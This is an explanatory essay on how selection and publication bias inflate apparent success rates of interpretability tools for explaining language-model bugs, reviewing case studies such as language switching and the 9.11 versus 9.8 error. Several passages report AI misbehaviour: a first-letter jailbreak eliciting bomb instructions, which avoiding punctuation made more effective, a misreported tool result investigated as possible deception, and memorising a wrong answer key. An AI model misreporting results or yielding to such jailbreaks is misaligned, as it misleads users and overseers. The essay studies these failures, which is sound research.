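# Selection bias in published case studies of explained model bugs

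## Published explanations of model bugs and the streetlight effect

People build chatbots on language models, which are programs that continue text, and these chatbots make mistakes that their developers can see but often cannot explain. The cause of a mistake lies somewhere in the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well, not in a rule that someone wrote. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do, and its researchers occasionally publish an explanation of why a model made one particular mistake. How well these explanations reflect researchers' ability to explain model mistakes in general depends on how the researchers came to study those mistakes rather than others.

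A model bug, or failure, is a behaviour of a trained model that its developers or users regard as a mistake. The definition depends on human judgement because a language model, unlike most ordinary software, mostly lacks a specification that its behaviour could violate. An undiscovered bug is then a behaviour that people would regard as a mistake if they saw it.

### Describing a bug and explaining it

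Suppose a model adds up invoices wrongly, and a user notices that it happens only with totals above ten thousand. Knowing this may be enough to work around the problem, but it only describes when the bug occurs. The user could make the description more precise with a counterfactual test, which means changing one thing in the input and measuring whether the behaviour changes. For example, the user could keep the amounts and swap the currency sign.

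Explaining a failure means giving the cause of one that somebody has already identified. An explanation from the inside gives that cause in terms of what the model computed to reach the wrong output. In the invoice case, an internal signal for calendar years might respond to five-digit numbers and distort the sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise distinguishes behavioural work, which studies pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic work, which examines the internal computations that connect them. The distinction matters in practice because two bugs with the same outward description can have different causes and need different repairs.

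Published explanations of model bugs are rarely complete. An analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A circuit is the part of a model's computation that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in that behaviour.

### Four tools, and what goes in and comes out

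A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the state of the computation at each token is a long list of numbers called an activation. All the tools below start from activations, which people can't interpret in raw form.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation and returns a short list of active features, with a strength for each, drawn from a large dictionary it learned in training. Standard training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activation, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the features, z is the list of feature strengths and λ sets how heavily those strengths are penalised. No term in that formula measures whether a person can understand the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the features are named afterwards,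 when a person or another model looks at the passages where a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common.

An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal features influenced its choice of one output token on one prompt, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a made-up organisation. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a small model continued with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for using each word's first letter to a feature for writing "DAG". The word "National" hardly appears. The researchers suspect that it acts through attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and their method does not explain attention. Even a short prompt can yield millions of connections, so they prune the graph,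 typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by a fifth.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a few short passages of English, and the reconstructor produces an activation from that English alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. Anyone can read the resulting text, but some of it is invented. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a general-audience account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that contains nothing like it. Šekrst and Geld think the problem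 extends beyond stray details. A successful reconstruction shows that the text holds enough information to identify the right activation, but the text can still be wrong about what that activation does.

An activation oracle takes activations and a question in plain language, and answers in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or what tone a hidden instruction had told the model to adopt. They then asked it about models and secrets that were not in its training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats text inversion as a serious confound in judging the answers, because an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from the text alone.

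In that case the oracle adds little to what a careful reader could learn from the conversation. The natural comparison is a transcript-only baseline, in which an investigator reads only the model's input and output. If that investigator reaches the same explanation, the oracle may have been quicker or more convenient, but it was not necessary.

### Why researchers interfere with the model

These tools produce an untested hypothesis. The usual check is an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

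Šekrst and Geld take their example from an earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the attribution graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin". That could have been a coincidence or an artefact of the method, so the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap should have failed if the graph had been wrong about the intermediate step.

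Attribution graphs need to be checked against the original model more than most methods do, because researchers compute them on a replacement model. In the replacement, interpretable features stand in for some of the original's components and are trained to imitate them. The replacement can produce the same output as the original through different computations, so Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features and measured the effects in the original model. The results mostly agreed with their graphs.

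NLAs allow a similar test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's description of the activation pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and its carrots with cheese. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

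Even when an intervention succeeds, people can still disagree about what the researchers changed. In another experiment, the same team edited a description of which answers would earn a reward, and the model's choices changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state had a causal effect on the choice, but not that it must have been a belief, since a representation of the instructions or a simple tendency towards one output would respond to the edit in the same way.

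Experiments of this kind also need a repeatable failure, meaning one that recurs often enough under the same input for researchers to test. If a model made a mistake once, for one user, and never again, researchers have nothing to compare the altered run with.

### Which failures, and in which models

Explaining a failure starts from somebody's complaint, while finding one means identifying a failure that nobody had noticed. A developer who sees a model answer an English question in Russian and asks why is trying to explain a failure. Anthropic's tests in which Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined are closer to finding one. Some of those transcripts contained no remark about being in a test, yet the NLA output included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Someone reading only the transcript would have had no reason to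 ask whether Claude suspected a test. However, other transcripts contained explicit suspicions of this kind, so the researchers already knew what sort of thing to look for.

A natural failure arises unintentionally from ordinary training or use, as the switch into Russian did. A planted flaw is one that researchers train into a model to test whether a method can find it. For example, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without ever stating it. Another example is Anthropic's variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motivation that leads it to put chocolate into every recipe and ask for tips.

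Planted flaws let researchers count how often a method succeeds, because the right answer is already known. But they may not resemble flaws that arise naturally. One known concern is that narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that are unusually easy to read. To reduce that risk, researchers mixed ordinary chat into the Taboo models' training data until it made up 90% of the total.

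It also matters whether the bug was in a released model or in a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. The language switching occurred in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. The developer of a checkpoint has the training data and can change it and continue training. Once a model is released, a vast number of people send it prompts that no tester thought of, and outsiders who study it usually cannot see what went into its training.

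### Selection bias and the lamppost

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the cases a conclusion is about. A garage's album of finished restorations is good evidence that its mechanics can restore a car, but poor evidence about the next car they see, because the album leaves out the wrecks they turned away and the jobs they abandoned. Adding more photographs of finished restorations would not correct this bias.

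Published explanations of model bugs lack a count of the failures researchers tried to explain, including those they gave up on. Without that count, readers can't tell whether ten published explanations came from twelve attempts or two hundred. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's standing problems, and note that published work often presents carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results and coverage statistics.

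The streetlight effect is named after a joke. A policeman finds a drunk under a lamppost, looking for a coin he lost a block away, and the drunk explains that he is looking there because there is more light. In *Joke*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) found that version in a 1945 joke dictionary and an older one in the October 1932 issue of *Boys' Life*, where the searcher is sober and has lost a five-dollar bill.

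The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the study of scientific method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He called the error "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled a good deal of work in behavioural science. It is now more commonly called the streetlight effect, and it means searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. Kaplan paired it with what he called the law of the instrument, by which a small boy with a hammer finds that everything needs pounding. Both apply to a researcher who has a new interpretability tool and can choose which bugs to try it on.

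Interpretability researchers have made this complaint about their own field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, uses "streetlight interpretability", a phrase from a 2023 piece by Casper, to mean studying AI systems only under ideal conditions. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds that many studies look at the choice of a single next token, whereas people use these models to write long answers. These criticisms concern research tasks in general, many of which models perform correctly. The same pattern plausibly holds for bugs, but that claim needs separate evidence.

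*Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short post on the blog The Universe of Disco, argues that someone who knows their wallet fell in a dark alley wastes time searching under the lamp, but someone who has no idea where it fell does well to start there, provided they are willing to search the alley later. Researchers whose tools are still new are mostly in the second position, so it is reasonable for them to begin with bugs they have a chance of explaining. The risk lies in drawing conclusions about harder bugs from the ones they managed to explain.

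If researchers explained bugs that they already knew about, could reproduce and had a suitable tool for, they may still be able to infer a good deal about other bugs from those explanations, provided that how a bug gets noticed has little to do with its cause. The inference is much weaker if the two are related. For example, a bug that depends on one feature at one token may be easy to reproduce and easy to trace, while one that builds up from many small influences over a long conversation may be neither.

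## How successive choices inflate an apparent success rate

Before a model bug appears in a published case study, someone has to notice it and reproduce it. A researcher then has to try to explain it and write up the attempt, whether or not they find a cause. The published success rate is the share of published attempts that report an explanation, so it excludes bugs that dropped out at any of these stages.

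Leaving bugs out does not by itself bias the published success rate. If researchers chose one bug in ten by lottery, then used a second lottery to choose which attempts to publish, the published rate would be noisy but right on average. Bias can arise when some bugs are more likely than others to pass a stage of selection.

One can calculate the distortion with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new information. Sort the bugs into types, such as easy and hard. The share of type k among the bugs that researchers attempt is

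P(k | attempted) = P(attempted | k) × P(k) / Σⱼ P(attempted | j) × P(j)

where the sum runs over all the types. The success rate among attempts, s, is an average of the tool's success rates on the different types, weighted by those shares:

s = Σₖ P(explained | k) × P(k | attempted)

If researchers publish a success with probability w₁ and a failed attempt with probability w₀, the published success rate is

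P(explained | published) = w₁s / (w₁s + w₀(1 − s))

The formula for s assumes that researchers choose at random within each type. If they pick the most promising of the easy bugs, s rises further.

The term P(attempted | k) combines three stages, because someone must notice a bug and reproduce it before researchers can attempt to explain it. The combined selection can be strong even if no single stage is very selective. If an easy bug is two and a half times as likely as a hard one to get through each stage, it is almost sixteen times as likely to get through all three.

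### An invented example

Suppose a model has 1,000 bugs, of which 200 are easy to explain and 800 are hard. A tool explains 50% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. If researchers tried it on all of them, they would explain 100 easy bugs and 40 hard ones, or 14% of the total.

The researchers try the tool on 80% of the 200 easy bugs and 5% of the 800 hard ones, which makes 160 easy attempts and 40 hard ones. The tool still succeeds on 50% of the easy bugs they attempt and 5% of the hard ones, so they explain 80 easy bugs and 2 hard ones. That is 82 successes in 200 attempts, or 41%.

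They then publish 90% of their successes and 10% of their failed attempts. On average, that gives 73.8 published successes and 11.8 published failures, so about 86% of publications report success.

| Stage | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 14% |
| Attempted | 160 | 40 | 200 | 41% |
| Published | 80 | 5.6 | 85.6 | 86% |

Much of this inflation comes from the choice of what to publish. If the researchers had picked their 200 bugs at random, they would have explained 28 of them, or 14%, but with the same publishing habits the published success rate would have been 59%. The bias remains among hard bugs alone. The tool explains only one hard bug in twenty, but about a third of the published attempts on hard bugs are successes (1.8 of 5.6).

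In the example, successes are published nine times as readily as failures, a stronger preference than researchers have measured in some other fields. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), followed 221 survey experiments from a single funding programme, whose archive let them count the unpublished ones. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, against 20% of those with null results, and researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. For antidepressant trials, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites publication rates of 98% for positive trials and 48% for negative ones. With the survey experiments' rates, the published success rate in the example would be 68%. With the antidepressant trials' rates, it would be 59%, still more than four times the true rate.

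A reader who sees only the published 86% success rate can't infer that the tool explained 14% of all bugs. A tool that explained 41% of all bugs would produce the same published rate if researchers tried it on a random sample and kept the same publishing habits, as would one that explained 86% if they sampled at random and published every result.

### A skewed mix of bugs

Easy bugs make up 20% of the failures in the example, 80% of the attempts and 98% of the published explanations. A reader of those explanations could reasonably conclude that nearly all model bugs are easy. Correcting the inflated success rate would not fix this separate error, because a reader who learned that the true rate was 14% would still have almost no examples of the other bugs.

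*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of selection in genetics. Some experiments test thousands of genes at once and return a list of "hits", the genes that turned out to matter. Fifteen studies using the gene-editing method CRISPR found 9,268 hits and named 18 of them in their titles and abstracts. A large drop was inevitable because an abstract has room for only a few genes, but the 18 were not typical of the hits. Scientists had already studied them significantly more than the rest, whereas the full list of hits had received about as much attention as human genes in general. The skew therefore arose after the experiments, when researchers decided which genes to highlight.

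A skewed mix can also mislead people about causes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) re-tested well-known arguments based on cases chosen for their outcome. One argument came from studies of the fastest-growing developing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Governments in all five repressed or co-opted organised labour, and many scholars concluded that this contributed to growth.

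Geddes scored labour repression in a much larger set of developing countries, from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). When she compared the scores with growth in national income per person between 1960 and 1982, the relationship disappeared. The slope was slightly negative, and repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, but nobody studying the success stories had looked at them.

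Her comparison within East Asia is closer to what interpretability researchers do. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Specialists in the region had not picked those countries for their growth, but East Asian economies grew by an average of about 5% a year, against 1% in Africa, so choosing by region also selected for high growth. A researcher who picks bugs that are easy to reproduce isn't deliberately selecting for success either, but the effect is much the same if those bugs are also easier to explain.

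Geddes did not claim to have refuted the argument about labour, since a comparison that controlled for other factors might still show a link. She thought studies of selected cases were ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for suggesting theories, but not for testing them.

She warned against inferring that a trait shared by all the selected cases must be a cause, and against assuming that relationships within those cases hold everywhere. Interpretability researchers can guard well against the first mistake because they can test a suspected cause by intervening in the model, whereas nobody can rerun Taiwan's history with free unions. A successful intervention is evidence about the cause of one bug, even if the researchers ignored many others, but it doesn't justify conclusions about bugs in general.

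### False explanations

Every explanation in the invented example is correct, because the tool either finds the true cause or fails. Selecting easy bugs made the explanations unrepresentative but not wrong. Wrong explanations would appear only if the tool sometimes returned a convincing but false explanation when it failed.

Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such results. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that apparently responded to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper attributes the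 neural network results partly to statistical carelessness, but puts more weight on the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

Suppose that one failed attempt in ten produces a convincing but wrong explanation, and that researchers publish it as readily as a real success. In the example, 118 failed attempts yield about 12 wrong explanations alongside the 82 right ones, so 13% of apparent successes are false. If the researchers had picked their 200 bugs at random, they would have had about 17 wrong explanations and 28 right ones, and 38% of apparent successes would have been false. Choosing easy bugs lowers this proportion because the tool fails on them less often.

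The researchers' 40 attempts on hard bugs would produce only about six explanations, four wrong and two right. The cases that seem to prove that a tool works on hard bugs therefore need the most checking, for instance by running the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomised weights.

### How a known success discourages exploration

The example treats researchers' choice of bugs as fixed, but published results influence what people attempt next. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, studied this influence with a treasure-hunting game. The 180 participants played in groups of five. Each group had five mountains to choose from, each hiding a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), in ascending order of value. Players took turns picking a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and then picked again from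 the same five. They earned the value of their gem both times, and in the main version any number of players could collect the full value from the same mountain. In some rounds, the researchers revealed the contents of one mountain before play began.

The participants played 720 rounds, 480 of them in the main version. When a round contained a diamond, the group found it every time if players started with no information, but only 45.5% of the time if the researchers had revealed a ruby. Exploration fell by 39 percentage points and group earnings by about 5%. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference.

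Settling for the ruby was reasonable for an individual player. Under one set of values in the experiment, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, so an unexplored mountain was worth 4 on average. A player who explored instead of taking the known ruby gave up 2 on average. In return, the player had a one-in-five chance of earning 5 more in the second period, an expected gain of 1. But all five players could move to a diamond once someone had found it, so the expected gain to the group was 5.

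A published explanation of a tractable kind of bug gives the next researcher reason to expect a decent return from similar bugs and to leave unfamiliar ones to somebody else. Publishing failed attempts would not narrow the search in the same way. If researchers publish mostly successes, most of the examples newcomers see will steer them toward tractable bugs.

How far this carries over to a research field depends partly on competition. When only three players could profit from each mountain, the effect of revealing a ruby was weaker, and when only one could, it vanished. Still, Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in four decades of research on the genetics of disease. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease by 2000, but nothing better, a later breakthrough was about 11 percentage points less likely than if they had found only weak candidates. (That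 figure is from the main regression; the abstract gives 16.)

### Bugs that nobody attempts

If researchers published every attempt and noted each bug's type, readers could correct the 41% in the example by reweighting each type's success rate by its share of all failures. The researchers explained 80 of 160 easy bugs and 2 of 40 hard ones. Easy bugs make up 20% of all failures and hard ones 80%, so the corrected rate is 0.2 × 80/160 + 0.8 × 2/40 = 14%. This estimate is unbiased but fragile, since one more success on a hard bug would have raised it by two points.

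Now suppose the researchers had attempted no hard bugs. They would have zero successes in zero attempts, so reweighting could not produce a success rate for hard bugs. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes among its conditions for reweighting health surveys that every group in the population has at least one member in the sample and that, within each group, the outcome does not affect who takes part. If every obese person avoids a survey of obesity, the survey will find none, however anyone weights it. Likewise, if researchers kept no record of their failed attempts, they would appear to have explained 100% of both easy and hard bugs, and any weighted average of the two would also be 100%.

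If no one has tried the tool on hard bugs, it might be able to explain none of them or all of them, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. That range is 80 points wide because hard bugs are 80% of the total. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general result that, without assumptions about the missing outcomes, the range is as wide as the missing share. Assumptions can narrow the range, but then the answer depends on them. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) discusses the same problem for a clinical trial that excludes patients aged 85 and over. A statistical model can still produce an estimate for those patients, but only by extrapolating from younger ones.

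Unnoticed bugs are never attempted, so they are always missing in this way. They are harder to allow for than the hard bugs in the example because nobody knows how many there are, and without that number nobody can calculate even a range as wide as 10% to 90%.

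## Which bugs have been explained in print, and who noticed them first

Eight bugs with published explanations show where researchers get their cases. Anthropic reported three of them in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to all three in their paper on NLAs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains two failures in Claude 3.5 Haiku: an invented citation and a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) examines a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues,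 2025) explains why models drift into unrelated text when told to repeat a single word.

In the remaining bug, a model answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. There are two different explanations, both based on the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published one in 2024 to demonstrate Monitor, its tool for inspecting neurons. Sandoval (2025) gave the other in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*.

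| Failure | Account | Who noticed it, and how | Tools | Check on the cause | Released model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | Anthropic; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Anthropic, before release; no further details | NLA, SAE | Prompt edit; matching training data | No, early checkpoints |
| Misreported tool result | Anthropic; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Anthropic's automated audit | SAE, attribution graph, NLA | Agreement between tools | Apparently yes |
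| Answer thrashing | Anthropic; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Anthropic's review of training data | Attribution graph, NLA | Wrong answer key in training | No, seen during training |
| Invented citation | Lindsey and colleagues | Already a familiar type of failure | Attribution graph | Suppressing and boosting features | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Lindsey and colleagues | Already a familiar type of failure | Attribution graph | Boosting features; prompt edit | Yes |
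| Endorsing a user's beliefs | Dupre la Tour and Mossing | No details | SAE | Steering | No details |
| Failure to repeat a word | Yona and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues, in 2023 | Analysis of neurons and attention | Switching off neurons; new failing inputs | Yes |
| 9.11 above 9.8 | Transluce | Already well known online | Descriptions of neurons | Switching off neurons | Yes |
| 9.11 above 9.8 | Sandoval | Already well known online | Attention transplants, SAE | Transplants in both directions | Yes |

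All eight bugs were visible in the models' output, and none of these accounts reports that researchers first found the failure with an interpretability tool. Researchers do report using such tools to discover other things, including glitch tokens, which are strings that make a model behave erratically, and models' unspoken suspicions that they are being tested. The eight bugs are well-known cases rather than a systematic sample, so they can't show how often bugs are found each way. In these cases, researchers usually knew of a particular mistake, or at least a familiar type of mistake, before they looked inside the model.

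### Claude Opus 4.6 and its training data

In some environments, early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In Anthropic's example, the model replied in Russian to a despairing message from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found signs of Russian in the model's activations before the word "vodka". An SAE feature for Russia became active at "next", and at "sitting", a tool that turns activations into free text described a message in "broken English, likely translated from Russian". The system card calls this tool an activation oracle, but it wrote open-ended descriptions instead of answering questions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the same investigation as a use of NLAs.

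The researchers then searched the tool's descriptions of five transcripts that ended with the model replying in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, references to the eventual language appeared long before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to settle on a user's native language with very little evidence, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in its fine-tuning data into English but left the replies in the original language. Such data would have taught the model to look for hints of a user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

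The explanation is unusually complete because it traces the bug from a signal inside the model back to a fault that the developer could correct. But all five transcripts contained a switch, so they can't show how often the model makes the same guess about a user and still answers in English. The researchers also don't report retraining the model without the faulty examples, which would have tested the cause directly.

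The misreported tool result was found in an automated audit, in which one model tests another in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user.

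An attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and an "ends in 91" feature from that calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The signs of deception appeared only after the model misreported the output, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. When they had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which suggests that it represented its own report as doubtful.

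The tools helped the researchers choose between two explanations, one of which would worry a developer much more than the other. But they based the choice on agreement between tools. Neither publication describes suppressing the earlier calculation to see whether the model would then report 492.

Anthropic identified answer thrashing while reviewing training data, having already seen it in Claude Opus 4.5. In one transcript, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. At one point it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." The answer key that determined its reward wrongly gave 48. Anthropic often saw the behaviour on problems with faulty answer keys. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they suspected memorisation before they used NLAs to investigate.

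The tools supported that suspicion. An attribution graph traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still processing the problem, and a description of one activation from the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. The case is therefore a good example of explaining a bug in training, but it provides little evidence about the bugs that users encounter.

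For both the language switching and the answer thrashing, the researchers confirmed their suspicions with training data that outsiders usually can't see.

### Familiar weaknesses in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied a released model and chose short prompts that showed known types of failure. They call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. They first explained why the model usually doesn't invent citations, then why it sometimes does.

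Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that push it to say it can't answer. In the attribution graphs, these features appear to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When they boosted the "known answer" features, it named a sport apparently at random.

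The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a member of their own team, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name, and this weakened its default caution even though it lacked knowledge of his papers.

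Contrary to expectation, boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The researchers generally had to push features well beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, so they inferred that they had found only part of the mechanism.

In the jailbreak, the model had to put together the first letters of some harmless words, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make one. It wrote the word, began to comply, and then stopped at the start of the next sentence. The attribution graph suggested that separate features had each contributed part of the spelling, and that the model had not represented the idea of a bomb until the word was in its output.

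This does not explain why the model didn't refuse immediately after writing the word. Attribution graphs do not show why a feature stayed inactive. After comparing prompts, the researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the request to make something. When they boosted a "make a bomb" feature at that point, features for harmful requests became active, as their hypothesis predicted.

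They also noticed that the refusal came at a sentence break, and reasoned that asking the model to avoid punctuation might delay it. This request did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. The result is useful evidence because it comes from changing the prompt, not from intervening inside the model. But the researchers could not fully explain the role of the sentence break. When they suppressed the "new sentence" features, the model mostly refused outright if they held attention fixed, but kept complying if they let attention change in response. The crucial step therefore seems to depend on attention, which their graphs do not explain.

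### A feature that encourages bad answers

The model that Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs inappropriately and sometimes responded well to the same prompt. They collected 148 pairs of bad and good answers and looked for SAE features that favoured the bad ones. For each feature, at each token of the prompt, they calculated

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts and d is the feature's direction. The gradient, g, measures how quickly the answer's log-loss rises or falls as the activation changes, and a higher log-loss means a less likely answer. A large δ therefore means that returning the feature to its average level would probably make the answer less likely. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's, and kept the 100 features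 with the largest differences. They needed this approximation because their SAEs typically have two million features, too many to test one by one.

They then tested the 100 features by steering, which means adding a feature to a model's activations or suppressing it. The top-ranked feature, which they call "provocative", had the strongest effect. Amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved model increased undesirable validation by 40%.

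The same feature ranked first in their other case study, of a model that was fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and became much more broadly misaligned. This is not a clear example of a natural failure, because the faulty training was deliberate, although the wider misalignment went beyond what the training data taught.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing found it surprising that one feature could drive two very different behaviours. An explanation based on that feature may not be very specific, since the feature could be a general influence towards extreme or inflammatory text. Steering shows what a feature can do when researchers amplify it, and the attribution score only estimates how much it contributed to the original answers. The account does not trace the bad answers to anything in the model's training, so a developer could suppress the feature but would not know which data to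 fix.

### Competing explanations of one wrong comparison

Transluce found that neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses were active while Llama 3.1 8B compared 9.8 with 9.11. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so an association with verses could favour the wrong answer. When the researchers switched off such neurons, the model answered correctly.

Sandoval found that the model was wrong every time the question was laid out as "Q:" and "A:", and right every time the layout was plainer. Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 (the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer) from a correct run into a faulty one. This corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying in the other direction produced the mistake just as reliably. Copying any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads was enough to correct the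 answer, while copying the odd-numbered heads had no effect. Sandoval concludes that the even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers.

The 1,000 successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, a setting at which it always chooses the most likely token, so repeating one prompt 1,000 times is close to counting one result 1,000 times. Other pairs of numbers offer a better test, and Sandoval tried four. Only one of them, 10.9 and 10.11, produced the mistake, and the repair failed on it. The paper nevertheless describes the repair as successful whenever the bug appears, which this failure contradicts. The repair worked on one of the two pairs that produced the mistake, which is weak support for a general claim about how the model compares numbers.

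*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this type of mistake to how models split numbers into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it might compare the final tokens and judge 9.11 larger because 11 is larger than 9. Sandoval's results suggest that tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Unless the format changed how the numbers were split, the model received the same number tokens in the layout that worked and the one that failed. It also compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both layouts, although the final tokens should have been just as misleading.

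The Bible-verse explanation has the same difficulty, since verse 8:12 comes after verse 8:7. An association with September 11 would be specific to 9.11, but would not explain the mistake about 10.11. All these accounts may be partly right. For example, tokenization could make the mistake possible, while associations and formatting determine when it happens. To find out, researchers could try both repairs on the same large set of number pairs and prompt formats. Until then, each successful repair shows that a component matters to the mistake, but neither rules out the other explanation.

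### Why models fail to repeat a word

When someone asks a model to repeat a single word many times, it can drift into unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues described this problem, which affects ChatGPT and early Llama models, in 2023. They noticed that the model's internal representation of the repeated word came to resemble that of the special marker at the start of a text, but they offered only intuitive explanations and called for further work.

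Yona and colleagues connected the problem to attention sinks. Language models typically give a disproportionate share of their attention to the first token of a text, which seems to help them write fluently. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token. A neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to that token's activation, and these values attract attention in the layers that follow. A long run of identical tokens triggers the same process.

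The reason lies in how attention averages information. Suppose that k other tokens come before n copies of a word, and that every attention score lies between −c and c. The combined weight on the k earlier tokens is then at most

k eᶜ / (k eᶜ + n e⁻ᶜ)

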